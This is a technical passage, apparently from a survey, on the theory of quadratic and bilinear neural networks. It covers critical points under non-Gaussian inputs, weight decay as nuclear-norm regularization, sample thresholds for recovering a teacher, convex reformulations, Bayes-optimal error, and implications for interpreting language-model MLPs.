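When κ differs from 3, the extra term (κ − 3)ΣᵢΔᵢᵢ² changes the weight of diagonal errors in Δ relative to off-diagonal ones, so the loss depends on how the teacher's eigenvectors are oriented relative to the independent inputs. Suppose the teacher is the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1, and the inputs are uniform on an interval, scaled to variance 1, which gives κ = 1.8. The formula gives 13 critical points instead of 3 for a one-unit student. All three axes are local minima, with losses of 8.0, 15.1 and 21.5, whereas with Gaussian data the student could leave the two worse axes. This happens because diagonal errors now add less to the loss relative to off-diagonal errors, which turning from one axis to another creates and which add as much as before.

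Arjevani and colleagues prove that the number of critical points can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. For some non-Gaussian distributions with independent inputs, a one-unit student has (3ᵈ − 1)/2 critical points instead of d, or 29,524 instead of 10 when d = 10. Each pattern of positive, negative and zero entries in the weight vector w gives a critical point, except the all-zero pattern. There are 3ᵈ − 1 such patterns, but w and −w give the same matrix, so the number of distinct critical points is half that.

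The theorem covers less than the "generic" data whose behaviour they say this describes. The proof assumes a diagonal teacher with distinct positive entries that differ by at most a factor of two, and very heavy tails, with κ at least 10d. The same number is also the generic Euclidean distance degree of the problem. *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Graziani, 2026) defines this degree as a count of complex critical points. Non-real solutions don't correspond to networks, so a particular dataset may produce far fewer critical points.

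A loss can also have many critical points without having bad minima. In the heavy-tailed case of the theorem, the loss is a convex function of the squared weights w₁², …, w_d², and every weight is nonzero at its minimum. All 2ᵈ⁻¹ choices of sign, counted up to an overall flip, are equally good, and every other critical point is a saddle. Training would therefore reach a global minimum, but when d = 10 it could end at any of 512 different matrices, none of which would share an eigenvector with the teacher. The uniform distribution has light tails and causes the opposite problem, since the teacher's eigenvectors remain solutions but training can stop at the wrong one.

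Arjevani and colleagues also repeated their experiment with uniform inputs and counted 42 distinct students after training, compared with 5 for Gaussian inputs. The uniform inputs had a third of the variance, which makes the gradients about nine times smaller, but they kept the same training settings, so some of the 42 may be unfinished runs. They see this dependence on the input distribution as a warning about the "potential dangers of theoretical works focusing exclusively on Gaussian data".

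### The data discriminant

As the teacher or the data distribution changes gradually, the critical points usually move without changing in number or type. Their number or type changes only when a critical point becomes degenerate, for example when two of them merge and disappear. The data discriminant is the set of teachers and distributions for which a critical point is degenerate. It divides the space of teachers and distributions into regions, and within each region the number of minima and saddle points stays the same.

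Arjevani and colleagues illustrate the idea with the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1. Given a point in the plane, the "teacher", they look for the points on the ellipse where the distance to the teacher is stationary. There are four if the teacher lies inside a diamond-shaped curve around the centre, called the discriminant, and two if it lies outside. The discriminant changes when distance is measured differently, for instance by giving horizontal errors more weight.

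In a quadratic network, the matrices of limited rank take the place of the ellipse, and the data determine how to measure distance. Under squared loss, only the fourth moments E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] matter. Even for 2 × 2 teachers and one-unit students, the discriminant is a polynomial with 5,938 terms if one allows every way of measuring distance. It becomes simple for a diagonal teacher with entries 2 and 1 and independent inputs, where the loss formula puts the borders at κ ≈ 2.30 and κ ≈ 4.65:

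- Between these values, the landscape is like the Gaussian one, with a single minimum along the first axis.
- Below 2.30, the second axis becomes a local minimum as well.
- Above 4.65, the minimum on the first axis splits into two, which move away from the axis on either side.

Inputs that are zero half the time and Gaussian otherwise have κ = 6. The best one-unit students then have weights of about (1.41, 0.58) and (1.41, −0.58), which point 22 degrees from the teacher's eigenvector. Their loss is 5.33, compared with 5.83 for the best student along that eigenvector. The two inputs are both nonzero only a quarter of the time, so an error in the x₁x₂ term adds little to the loss, and one unit can partly fit both squares. An analyst studying the student would find an eigenvector that mixes two inputs the teacher treats separately.

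### A loss floor and the recovery of narrow teachers

Gamarnik and colleagues bound the loss of a student that misses at least one direction, for networks whose output weights are all +1, with a full-rank teacher and independent inputs. Let λ be the teacher's smallest eigenvalue. If the inputs have variance 1, every student with a rank-deficient matrix has an average loss of at least λ² times the smaller of κ − 1 and 2, and some rank-deficient student has a loss of at most λ² times the larger of κ and 3. For the teacher with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and Gaussian inputs, these bounds are 2 and 3, and the best two-unit student has a loss of 2.5.

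The paper calls this lower bound an energy barrier. If inputs only take the values 1 and −1, then κ = 1 and the bound is zero. A narrow student can then match the target exactly. For example, 3x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃² is always 6, which a single unit can compute as 6x₁².

The barrier also helps students that are wide enough. Below it, S has full rank, so every critical point is a global minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps keeps the loss below the barrier, so a student that starts there reaches the teacher's function, given enough examples. The proof that the student's matrix ends close to the teacher's requires more than d¹⁸ examples, although Gamarnik and colleagues expect this number could be reduced.

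They show how to start below the barrier only for random teachers with many more than d² units. The matrix of such a teacher is close to a multiple of the identity, so it has almost no structure to find, and the student starts at that multiple. For the teacher with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, even the best multiple of the identity has a loss of 4, which is above the barrier.

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, study the reverse case, in which the teacher is narrow and the student has at least d units. The inputs are Gaussian and all output weights are positive. They prove that gradient flow from a random start reaches zero training loss. Whether it has then found the teacher depends on whether any other matrix without negative eigenvalues fits the data. For a teacher with m*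 units, where m* < d, they estimate that the teacher's matrix becomes the only one at about

n = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2

examples. With 1,000 inputs and a one-unit teacher, that is 1,999 examples, whereas a full-rank teacher requires d(d + 1)/2 = 500,500.

The saving comes from requiring that S have no negative eigenvalues. Suppose S fits all the data from a one-unit teacher but differs from S*. Since S* has rank one, S − S* has at most one negative eigenvalue, and with at least d examples it must have exactly one. Every input satisfies xᵀ(S − S*)x = 0, so after some are flipped to −x, all the inputs lie on the surface of a single elliptical cone. With enough random inputs, some will lie inside the cone spanned by the others, which is impossible if they all lie on such a surface.

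This proof covers only one-unit teachers in the limit of large d. It shows that fewer than 2d examples almost never suffice, and that with more than 2d the probability of a unique solution is positive, though not necessarily close to one. For wider teachers, the formula comes from counting constraints, and simulations with 4, 8 and 16 inputs agree with it.

Recovering a one-unit teacher is also known as phase retrieval. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite numerical results on this problem in which gradient descent needs about 7d examples without the extra width. A student as wide as the teacher has no bad minima under the average Gaussian loss, but on a finite sample it is harder to train than a wide one. The wide student can converge slowly, however. With unlimited data, its loss eventually falls exponentially when the teacher has full rank, but only as 1/t² when the teacher is narrow, because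 the d − m* unneeded eigenvalues shrink slowly. If training stops early, the learned matrix still contains small eigenvalues unrelated to the task.

### Activations inside a language model

For a single output, transformer MLPs are wide enough that the rank limit matters less than the conditions on signs and data, which are harder to meet. Bilinear units can contribute eigenvalues of either sign, so the recovery threshold for narrow teachers does not apply to them, and a wide student again needs d(d + 1)/2 examples to determine S.

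Gamarnik and colleagues give a condition that requires more examples than that but no randomness. If the matrices xxᵀ from the training inputs span all symmetric matrices, any network that perfectly fits a quadratic teacher's labels on those inputs computes the teacher's function on every input. Language models train on far more tokens than this requires, so their activations could plausibly meet the condition, except where normalization prevents it. For example, if a normalization step makes the entries of every input vector sum to zero, many different matrices S give the same outputs. Ignoring the all-ones direction, which never occurs in these inputs, removes the ambiguity. The assumption that a quadratic teacher produced the labels is still unrealistic.

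The conclusions of the Gaussian landscape theorem hold for any rotationally symmetric distribution, because its fourth moments have the same form as a Gaussian's. They also hold for correlated Gaussian inputs, because a linear change of coordinates removes the correlations without changing any ranks. But the student then approximates the teacher's matrix in the new coordinates, which favours directions with high variance. Normalizing a transformer's activations to a fixed length does not make all directions equally likely, and there is little reason to expect the entries of an activation vector to be independent, since earlier layers compute them from the same text.

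Sparse features would be a more serious departure from the Gaussian case. Pearce and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which model activations as sums of features, few of which are active at once. If a feature is active in a fraction p of cases and its value is Gaussian when active, its kurtosis is 3/p, or 300 for p = 1%. Suppose there are 1,000 such features, independent and scaled to variance 1, and the error matrix is Δ = uuᵀ, where u has length 1. The Gaussian formula gives an average squared error of 3 for every u. The true value is 3.3 if u is spread evenly over all the features, but 300 if u is a single feature.

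Erba and colleagues also assume random inputs in their theory, but suggest that Gaussian universality arguments could relax this assumption to some extent. In this example, the Gaussian approximation works well for directions that mix many features but fails for the single-feature directions that an analyst hopes to find.

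## Weight decay and exact low-rank solutions

When many interaction matrices fit the training data perfectly, weight decay can determine which one training finds. If the output weights are fixed, weight decay favours low-rank matrices, where many eigenvalues are exactly zero rather than just small.

### From squared weights to the nuclear norm

Collect the hidden weights in an m × d matrix W whose k-th row is wₖ. If every output weight is +1, then S = WᵀW. The i-th diagonal entry of S is the sum of the squares in the i-th column of W, so

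tr S = Σᵢ Σₖ Wₖᵢ² = ‖W‖²_F.

The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, which for a matrix without negative eigenvalues is the nuclear norm ‖S‖_*. A penalty of λ‖W‖²_F on the weights is therefore a penalty of λ‖S‖_* on S. With at least d units, training amounts to minimizing the loss plus λ‖S‖_* over all matrices S without negative eigenvalues, which is a convex problem.

When the output weights are fixed at +1 for some units and −1 for others, S = P − N, where P comes from the positive units and N from the negative ones. The weight decay penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is then tr P + tr N. Adding the same matrix to P and N leaves S unchanged but raises the penalty. The split with the smallest penalty gives P the positive eigenvalues of S and N the negative ones, and its penalty is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, which is again the nuclear norm. Erba and colleagues prove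 this equivalence for networks with at least d units of each sign. Because a bilinear unit is a pair of squared units of opposite sign, the result also holds, up to a constant factor, for a one-output bilinear layer with at least d hidden units and fixed output weights of equal size.

### How an eigenvalue reaches zero

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the target matrix T is fully observed. Suppose we minimize

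½‖S − T‖²_F + θ‖S‖_*

over matrices without negative eigenvalues. Whatever eigenvalues S has, it fits T best when its eigenvectors are those of T, matched in order of size. The problem then splits into one small problem for each eigenvalue t of T, which is to find the s ≥ 0 that minimizes ½(s − t)² + θs. The slope of this function is s − t + θ. If t is larger than θ, the slope is zero at s = t − θ. Otherwise the function rises from the start, and the best choice is s = 0.

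For example, let T have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0.2, and let θ = 0.5. The solution has eigenvalues 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the third direction disappears exactly. A unit along the third eigenvector with a weight vector of length w contributes ½(w² − 0.2)² + 0.5w² = 0.02 + 0.3w² + 0.5w⁴ to the regularized loss. This is lowest at w = 0, so the unit's weights are also exactly zero at the minimum.

Penalizing the squared entries of S instead would keep all three directions. Replacing θ‖S‖_* with ¼‖S‖²_F divides every eigenvalue by 1.5, which gives 2, 0.67 and 0.13.

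Thresholding can mislead anyone who reads the matrix. It shrinks the two remaining eigenvalues by the same amount, which changes their ratio from 3:1 to 5:1. It also removes a real direction that was weaker than the threshold.

S can have eigenvalues of exactly zero even when T is not observed directly. For any dataset and any convex loss, Du and Lee's conditions hold at the optimum: G + λI has no negative eigenvalue and (G + λI)S = 0, where G is the gradient of the loss without the penalty. An eigenvector of S can therefore have a nonzero eigenvalue only if increasing that eigenvalue would reduce the unpenalized loss at a rate of exactly λ. The rate is not higher in any direction, and an eigenvector with a lower rate has eigenvalue zero because the penalty outweighs the gain.

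### The theorem

These conditions describe the solution without predicting its rank or test error. Erba and colleagues predict both for random data. Their student has m ≥ d units with output weights fixed at +1, and each unit's average output is subtracted, so that

f(x) = tr(S(xxᵀ − I))/√d, with S = WᵀW/√(md).

The inputs are standard Gaussian. A teacher of the same form with m* units produces the labels, with added Gaussian noise of variance Δ. Training minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ‖W‖²_F, which is equivalent to minimizing

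Σᵢ (yᵢ − tr(S(xᵢxᵢᵀ − I))/√d)² + λ√(md) tr S

over matrices without negative eigenvalues. The theorem applies in the limit where d, the number of examples n and both widths go to infinity together, while the sample ratio α = n/d² and the relative widths κ* = m*/d and κ = m/d stay fixed.

In this limit, the learned matrix has the same eigenvalue distribution as

(S* + δZ − bI)₊,

where Z is a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries of variance 1/d off the diagonal, and the plus sign means that negative eigenvalues become zero. Finite data thus blur the teacher's matrix with noise of strength δ, and weight decay then subtracts a threshold b from every eigenvalue, as in the fully observed case.

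Two scalar equations determine δ and b. Rearranged into a form that is easier to interpret than the printed one, they are

δ² = (E + Δ/2)/(2α) and b = λ√κ/(4(α − ν)).

Here E is the test error, half the average squared difference from the teacher's noiseless output, which equals ‖S − S*‖²_F/d. ν is the effective number of parameters divided by d². It measures how strongly the thresholded matrix responds to small changes in the matrix before thresholding. Without thresholding, all of the roughly d²/2 free entries respond fully, so ν = ½. Since E and ν depend on δ and b, the equations have to be solved together. The solution, which Erba and colleagues prove is unique, gives the test error, the training loss and the distribution of the singular values of W, including the fraction that are exactly zero.

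The first equation describes a feedback loop between error and noise. Each label mixes all the entries of S, so an error in one part of S acts as noise in the estimate of every other part. More examples weaken this noise, which reduces the error and so weakens the noise further. When α is very large, δ tends to zero, b tends to λ√κ/(4α), and the solution is exactly that of the fully observed problem.

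The student's width appears only in the product λ√κ, so a network with 100d units and one-tenth the λ reaches the same training loss, test error and spectrum as one with d units. The theorem also covers students with fewer than d units, as long as the rank of the unconstrained solution does not exceed their width.

For narrower students, the rank limit makes the matrix problem non-convex, and the proof fails. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) proposes the natural extension, in which the solution can keep only the m largest eigenvalues of S* + δZ − bI. The resulting formula matches simulations with 400 inputs down to a single hidden unit, but the paper leaves a rigorous proof as an open problem.

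### Proof and simulations

The proof first replaces the network with the matrix problem and adds a tiny penalty on ‖S‖²_F to make the minimizer unique. A universality argument then shows that replacing each matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√d with a random symmetric Gaussian matrix does not change the limiting errors. Next, Erba and colleagues construct an approximate message passing algorithm, an iterative method whose average behaviour follows simple equations when the measurements are random. Its fixed point is the minimizer of the convex problem, so those equations describe the minimizer too. Finally, the proof takes the extra penalty to zero. The algorithm is used only in the proof, and the theorem applies to any method that reaches the global minimum.

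Gradient descent should be such a method. Erba and colleagues cite Arjevani and colleagues' theorem for this, but Du and Lee's theorem fits better because it allows weight decay.

The main simulation used a network with 300 inputs, a teacher with 60 units (so κ* = 0.2) and no label noise. Gradient descent started from small random weights and ran for 10,000 steps, repeated 16 times with different teachers and training sets. The test errors agreed closely with the theorem, even where they were very small. With label noise of variance 0.5, the results also followed the predicted curve, both for the 300-input network trained with a faster optimizer and for the matrix problem with 50 and 100 inputs solved with a convex solver. Histograms of the singular values from 16 runs with 400 inputs matched the predicted distribution at several sample ratios. These experiments show that the limit is already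 accurate at moderate sizes, but they use the same random inputs and quadratic teachers as the theorem, so they don't test how well the limit describes other data.

### How many examples are enough

Without label noise, and with a very small penalty, the theorem gives two sample thresholds for a teacher with random weights. Above the interpolation threshold, the teacher's matrix is the only one without negative eigenvalues that fits the data. Erba and colleagues find that this happens at

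α = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4 if κ* < 1, and α = ½ otherwise.

Counting free matrix entries explains the formula. A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 free entries. A teacher with κ*d units leaves (1 − κ*)d directions unused, and the symmetric matrices on those directions have about (1 − κ*)²d²/2 free entries. Ruling out negative eigenvalues reduces the number of examples needed by half of this second count, to d²/2 − (1 − κ*)²d²/4.

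Perfect recovery requires fewer examples. Many matrices may still fit the data, but the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which weight decay selects in the limit of small λ, is the teacher's. For κ* = 0.2, solving the paper's equations gives α ≈ 0.256. The same calculation for a network with output weights of both signs gives about 0.286.

| Event, for a teacher with 60 units and 300 inputs | α | Examples |
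|---|---|---|
| A network with positive output weights can no longer fit random labels | 0.25 | 22,500 |
| Weight decay recovers the teacher, positive output weights | 0.256 | 23,000 |
| Weight decay recovers the teacher, output weights of both signs | 0.286 | 25,700 |
| Only the teacher's matrix fits, positive output weights | 0.34 | 30,600 |
| Only the teacher's matrix fits, output weights of both signs | 0.5 | 45,000 |

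The fourth row contradicts the estimate by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues in the previous section, which gives 16,470 examples for this teacher. Erba and colleagues conclude that the estimate is wrong when the teacher's width grows in proportion to d, because it falls below d²/4, where a student can fit even random labels. The settings differ in one respect, however. The average label reveals the trace of S* with plain squares, but not when each unit's average output is subtracted. If the trace is known, all the matrices that fit have nearly the same nuclear norm, and the two thresholds should coincide at about 23,000. That is still well above 16,470, which is close to the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank 60. This parameter count underestimates how many examples a student needs when its rank is not limited to 60.

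When the teacher is much narrower than the input, there is no noise, and the penalty is very small, the test error stays at the level of a constant prediction up to ½m*d examples, then falls and reaches zero at 3m*d. A teacher with 10 units and 1,000 inputs would need about 30,000 examples, compared with 500,500 for a full-rank teacher. These thresholds come from a limit that takes d to infinity before κ* goes to zero, so they are less reliable for teachers with only one or two units.

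Label noise rules out perfect recovery and moves the interpolation threshold towards d²/4. If λ is also small, the test error peaks there, because the network has just enough freedom to fit the noise, which leaves no range of solutions to choose from. In a network with output weights of both signs, the peak is at α = ½, where Erba and colleagues find that the error diverges. Stronger weight decay flattens the peak.

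The learned matrix can have a higher rank than the teacher even when some of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. In the 60-unit example, the equations imply a rank of about 131 just below the recovery threshold. The 71 extra eigenvalues are noise that exceeds the threshold b. They are tiny, so an analyst could recognize them by the gap in the spectrum, but counting all the nonzero eigenvalues would overstate the teacher's width by a factor of about two.

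The learned rank can also underestimate the teacher's. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers whose i-th eigenvalue is √d · i^(−γ), so none is zero. With d = 400 and γ = 1, the eigenvalues are 20, 10, 6.7 and so on. If noise is negligible and b = 0.5, the learned matrix has rank 39, while the teacher's has rank 400. The spectrum has no gap at the point where the penalty cuts it off. For such teachers, the equations are a heuristic extension of the theorem, though simulations support them.

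### Why this is not kernel regression

The prediction of a quadratic network is linear in the products xᵢxⱼ, but ordinary regression on those products can give different results. With a penalty on the squared entries of S, this regression is kernel ridge regression with a quadratic kernel. It treats all directions in the space of matrices alike, so its error depends on the teacher only through the sum of the teacher's squared eigenvalues. A teacher with one large eigenvalue is therefore as hard to learn as one with many small eigenvalues and the same sum of squares.

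With a vanishing ridge penalty, kernel regression on n noiseless examples recovers only the projection of S* onto n random directions in a space of about d²/2 dimensions. Its error is 1 − 2α times that of a constant prediction. In the example above, weight decay on the hidden weights recovers the teacher perfectly at 23,000 examples, while kernel regression still has 49 percent of the constant prediction's error. Kernel regression reaches zero error only at about 45,000 examples, whatever the teacher's rank.

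Kernel regression and training a quadratic network with weight decay both fit the same functions by convex optimization, and only the penalty differs. The network learns which input directions matter, while kernel regression does not. This is an advantage only when the teacher uses few directions. If the teacher has full rank, both methods need about d²/2 examples for perfect recovery.

### A convex program for any dataset

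Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, start from an actual training set rather than a random model of one. They fix the length of each hidden weight vector at 1, train the output weights, and penalize β Σₖ |aₖ|. For squared units, they prove that the best network comes from solving

minimize loss(S) + β‖S‖_*

over all symmetric matrices. An eigenvalue decomposition of the solution gives the weights, with the eigenvectors as hidden weights and the eigenvalues as output weights. The network needs only as many units as the solution has nonzero eigenvalues, so d units are always enough.

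This is the same matrix problem as in the previous theory with output weights of both signs. If a unit has a hidden vector of length 1 and output weight a, rescaling the vector to length √|a| and replacing the output weight with its sign, ±1, doesn't change the function the unit computes. The original penalty |a| equals the squared length of the rescaled vector.

The method extends to activations of the form au² + bu + c, which can roughly imitate other functions. For example, 0.09u² + 0.5u + 0.47 approximates ReLU between −5 and 5. Each unit then contributes quadratic, linear and constant terms, which the program keeps consistent using two (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrices, one for positive and one for negative output weights. Neither matrix may have negative eigenvalues, and in each the last diagonal entry must equal the sum of the other diagonal entries, because each hidden weight vector has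 length 1. Bartan and Pilanci give a procedure that splits any such matrix into valid units, whose weight vectors are generally not perpendicular. The network needs at most 2(d + 1) units.

The conditions are mild in one respect, since the result holds for any inputs, any labels and any convex loss. The choice of penalty is more restrictive. Suppose one unit has to contribute an eigenvalue of size s. With ordinary weight decay on both layers, the cheapest way to do this costs

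min (a² + ‖w‖²) subject to |a|‖w‖² = s, which is about 1.89 s^(2/3).

The penalty on S is then proportional to the sum of |s|^(2/3) over the eigenvalues s of S. It favours low rank even more strongly than the nuclear norm. The penalty is 3.78 for two eigenvalues of 1 and 3.00 for a single eigenvalue of 2, while the nuclear norm is 2 in both cases. But this penalty is not convex. Its slope is infinite at s = 0, so an eigenvalue that starts at zero can stay there even when a large one would be better. An example is the bad minimum that weight decay on both layers creates at the origin.

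Bartan and Pilanci prove that this version of the problem is NP-hard in the limit of a small penalty, by constructing datasets on which finding the best network would solve the subset sum problem. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore handle every dataset efficiently, though typical datasets may still be easy. Penalizing the cubes of the weight norms instead, |a|³ + ‖w‖³, restores the nuclear norm and therefore the convex program. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, a 2024 paper that restates the theorem, also calls the penalty on absolute output weights crucial to the derivation.

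The computation needed to solve the program grows polynomially with the number of inputs, examples and units, but it can still be large. With d inputs, the unknowns are matrices with about d² entries. For squared loss, one shortcut is to compute a table of all the correlations between products of inputs in advance, after which the solving time doesn't depend on the number of examples. For d = 512, the table would have about 69 billion entries. The experiments ran on a laptop, mostly with a few dozen inputs and a few hundred examples.

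In one of them, with 10 inputs and 100 examples from a 10-unit teacher, stochastic gradient descent ended in worse local minima in some runs, while the convex solver found the global minimum in less time. The gain on new data is less clear. On 24 small classification datasets, with the same ReLU-like polynomial for both methods, the convex solution was more accurate than the network trained by gradient descent on 12, less accurate on 9 and equal on 3. The claim of better accuracy looks stronger in one column of results, which uses the best of three polynomials for the convex method.

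"Exact" therefore has two meanings here. Erba and colleagues give formulas that are exact as d goes to infinity. These formulas predict the error and spectrum before any data is sampled, but they don't give the solution for a particular dataset. Bartan and Pilanci give a program whose solution is the global minimum for a particular dataset of any size, but the solution's rank and test error are unknown until the program is solved.

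### What changes in a language model

| | Erba and colleagues | Bartan and Pilanci | Bilinear MLP in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gaussian | any | activations computed by earlier layers |
| Labels | quadratic teacher plus noise | any | text |
| Loss | squared | any convex loss | prediction loss, after further layers |
| Output weights | fixed | trained, absolute values penalized | trained, often with weight decay |
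| Outputs | one | one or several | hundreds or thousands |

The most serious difference is probably in the loss, which both results require to be convex in S. In a language model, an MLP's output passes through more layers before it affects the prediction, so the loss is generally not convex in that MLP's matrices, even if everything else stays fixed. Erba and colleagues list the single hidden layer among the main limitations of their theory.

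The convex program can handle C outputs by giving each its own pair of matrices, but the guarantee may then require up to 2(d + 1)C hidden units. For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that is 525,312 units, while a transformer MLP with these dimensions typically has a few thousand. A real layer has to share its hidden units among outputs, and applying weight decay to all its matrices gives a different penalty from the nuclear norm of each interaction matrix.

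The amount of data also differs. With d = 512, a billion tokens correspond to a sample ratio of about 3,800, far above every threshold in the table of examples. If a quadratic layer learned from a quadratic teacher at that ratio, the noise δ would be negligible and the data alone would determine S. Whether weight decay still removed directions would depend on how λ scales. With λ fixed, the threshold b shrinks as 1/n if the loss is summed over examples. But practitioners usually average the loss, which keeps b constant as n grows, so weak directions would remain missing from the matrix even though the data clearly supported them.

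## How much data and training a quadratic network needs

With weight decay, a wide network with positive output weights recovers a noiseless teacher with 60 units and 300 inputs from about 23,000 examples. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) helps judge whether that is a lot by computing what an ideal learner could do with the same data when the teacher's weights are random.

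### The best possible learner

The ideal learner knows the teacher's width, the distribution of its weights, the strength of the noise, and everything else about the problem except the weights themselves. It predicts the average output of all possible teachers, weighted by each teacher's probability given the data. No other method has a lower average squared error, so this learner's error is called the Bayes-optimal error. The teacher has m* = κ*d units with Gaussian weights and equal output weights, the inputs are Gaussian, and d goes to infinity with the sample ratio α = n/d² held fixed.

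The d² scale follows from the width, because a teacher with κ*d units has κ*d² weights and each label supplies only one number. Maillard and colleagues cite a calculation by Cui and colleagues in which no method beats linear regression if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. For a quadratic teacher with Gaussian inputs, linear regression amounts to predicting a constant.

As in the theory of weight decay, each label is a linear measurement of the teacher's matrix S*, and by the central limit theorem it behaves like a measurement with a random Gaussian matrix. Together, the n measurements are then worth as much as one direct but noisy view of the matrix,

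R = S* + δZ,

with Z the same random matrix as in that theory. Rearranging the printed formula also gives the same equation for the noise strength,

δ² = (E + Δ/2)/(2α),

where E is now the test error of the ideal learner. The two methods differ only in how they clean R. Weight decay thresholds the eigenvalues, while the optimal method keeps the eigenvectors of R and replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ − 2δ²h(λ), where h(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λ′) over the other eigenvalues λ′. Noise pushes eigenvalues apart and tilts the eigenvectors, and the formula compensates by pulling the eigenvalues back together. If R is pure noise, every eigenvalue becomes zero.

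This picture also explains when recovery is perfect. Suppose there is no label noise and the learner's error E is already small, so that δ² = E/(2α). The teacher leaves (1 − κ*)d directions unused. The learner can recognize and delete the noise among those directions, which make up a share (1 − κ*)² of the matrix, but the rest of the noise remains. The new error is

(1 − (1 − κ*)²)δ² = (2κ* − κ*²)E/(2α).

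If this is smaller than E, repeating the argument drives the error to zero. That requires

α > κ* − κ*²/2

for teachers with up to d units, and α > ½ for wider ones. Maillard and colleagues derive the same threshold from their equations and point out that it matches the number of free parameters in a symmetric matrix of rank m*.

The threshold is 0.18 for κ* = 0.2 and 0.375 for κ* = 0.5. With 300 inputs, that is 16,200 examples for a teacher with 60 units and 33,750 for one with 150. Weight decay therefore needs about 40 percent more examples than the minimum for the 60-unit teacher. The parameter count by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues gave 16,470 examples, which is too few for a wide student but about right for a learner that knows the teacher's width.

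The gap is larger for very narrow teachers. The Bayes-optimal error starts to fall at the same point as the error under weight decay, but reaches zero at m*d examples instead of 3m*d. For very wide teachers, the optimal error equals that of kernel regression, which is 1 − 2α times the error of a constant prediction. The matrix of such a teacher is a multiple of the identity plus what looks like Gaussian noise, so it has no low-rank structure for a better method to use. With label noise, the error falls smoothly towards zero as the data grow, without a sharp threshold at any width.

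Maillard and colleagues obtained these results with the replica method, a calculation from statistical physics that is usually right but is not a proof. Xu, Maillard and colleagues later proved the error formula in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025). Their proof assumes some label noise, however small, and excludes teachers whose width divided by d tends to 1. It doesn't cover the recovery threshold, which concerns noiseless labels, although Xu and colleagues believe the noise assumption can be relaxed. They also prove a version for rectangular matrices, which covers a toy model of learning from sequences of tokens.

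Maillard and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that alternates between estimating R from the current prediction errors and cleaning the estimate with the formula above. Its predicted error matched the optimal error in every case they examined, and simulations with 100 and 200 inputs agreed with the theory. There is a small gap for a teacher with a single unit, where d noiseless examples contain enough information but the corresponding algorithm needs about 1.13d.

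### Gradient descent and the size of the starting weights

People don't normally train neural networks with that algorithm, so Maillard and colleagues also tried gradient descent without weight decay. The student and teacher each had half as many hidden units as inputs, and the student's starting weights came from the same distribution as the teacher's weights. With noiseless labels, the test error was very close to twice the optimal error. When they averaged the outputs of 64 runs from different starting weights, the error fell to about the optimum.

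The error would be twice the optimum if each run produced a random matrix, drawn according to its probability given the data. The teacher's matrix and the student's would then be two independent draws from the same distribution. Each would lie at an average squared distance E from the mean, where E is the optimal error, so the average squared distance between them would be 2E. Averaging N runs would reduce the error to (1 + 1/N)E, which for 64 runs is within 2 percent of the optimum. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent does sample in this way, but have not proved it. With label noise, even the averaged prediction is worse than the optimum, and with enough data all runs converge to the same function, so averaging no longer helps.

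The noiseless result implies that, below the recovery threshold, half of the error in a learned matrix comes from the starting weights. An analyst could detect this part by comparing several runs and remove most of it by averaging their matrices.

Much smaller starting weights lead to a different solution. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* proves that gradient descent from such weights can find a low-rank matrix without weight decay. The student has d units with output weights of +1. Its starting weight vectors are perpendicular with small length ε, so S starts at ε²I. Each step multiplies the weights by I − ηM, where η is the step size and M is an estimate of S − S*. While S is close to zero, this factor is approximately I + ηS*, so the weights along an eigenvector of S* with eigenvalue λ grow by a factor of about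 1 + ηλ per step.

For example, let S* have eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0, and let η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. After 60 steps, the weights along the three eigenvectors are about 0.3, 0.02 and 0.001. The eigenvalues of S are the squares of these weights, about 0.09, 0.0003 and 0.000001, so S is close to rank one. The second eigenvalue becomes large later, and the third never grows. The student therefore learns the teacher's directions in order from largest eigenvalue to smallest, and each direction stops growing when its eigenvalue in S reaches that in S*.

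With limited data, M is only an estimate, and its errors could make unused directions grow too. The proof for general matrix sensing assumes that the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix (the restricted isometry property). As long as S has approximately low rank, M then acts on the weights almost as S − S* would, and the unused directions grow only slowly. If the nonzero eigenvalues of S* are of similar size, a teacher of rank r requires about dr² Gaussian measurements and √r steps, up to logarithmic factors. The final error is proportional to ε√d. A smaller ε also makes the result less sensitive to when training stops, because the number of steps before the guarantee applies grows only with log(1/ε), while the number of steps for which it holds grows as 1/√ε.

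Quadratic networks do not have the restricted isometry property when n is much smaller than d². One counterexample is the rank-one matrix uuᵀ, where u points along one of the training inputs. The measurement for that input is about d, so it alone adds about d²/n to the average squared measurement, which the property requires to be close to 1. The paper therefore modifies gradient descent slightly and proves a weaker result that requires about dr⁵c⁶ examples, where c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For a one-unit teacher, this is close to the best possible order. But with r = 10, the factor r⁵ is 100,000, so the bound is below d² only if the network has well over 100,000 inputs. The paper describes the dependence on r as probably loose.

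The low-rank bias comes from how the weights encode S. Gradient descent on the entries of S would add −ηM at each step, whatever the current value of S, so errors in unused directions would accumulate as fast as the signal. Starting from zero, it would end at the kernel regression solution. In the paper's simulations, gradient descent on S generalized worse even when a correction after each step removed negative eigenvalues.

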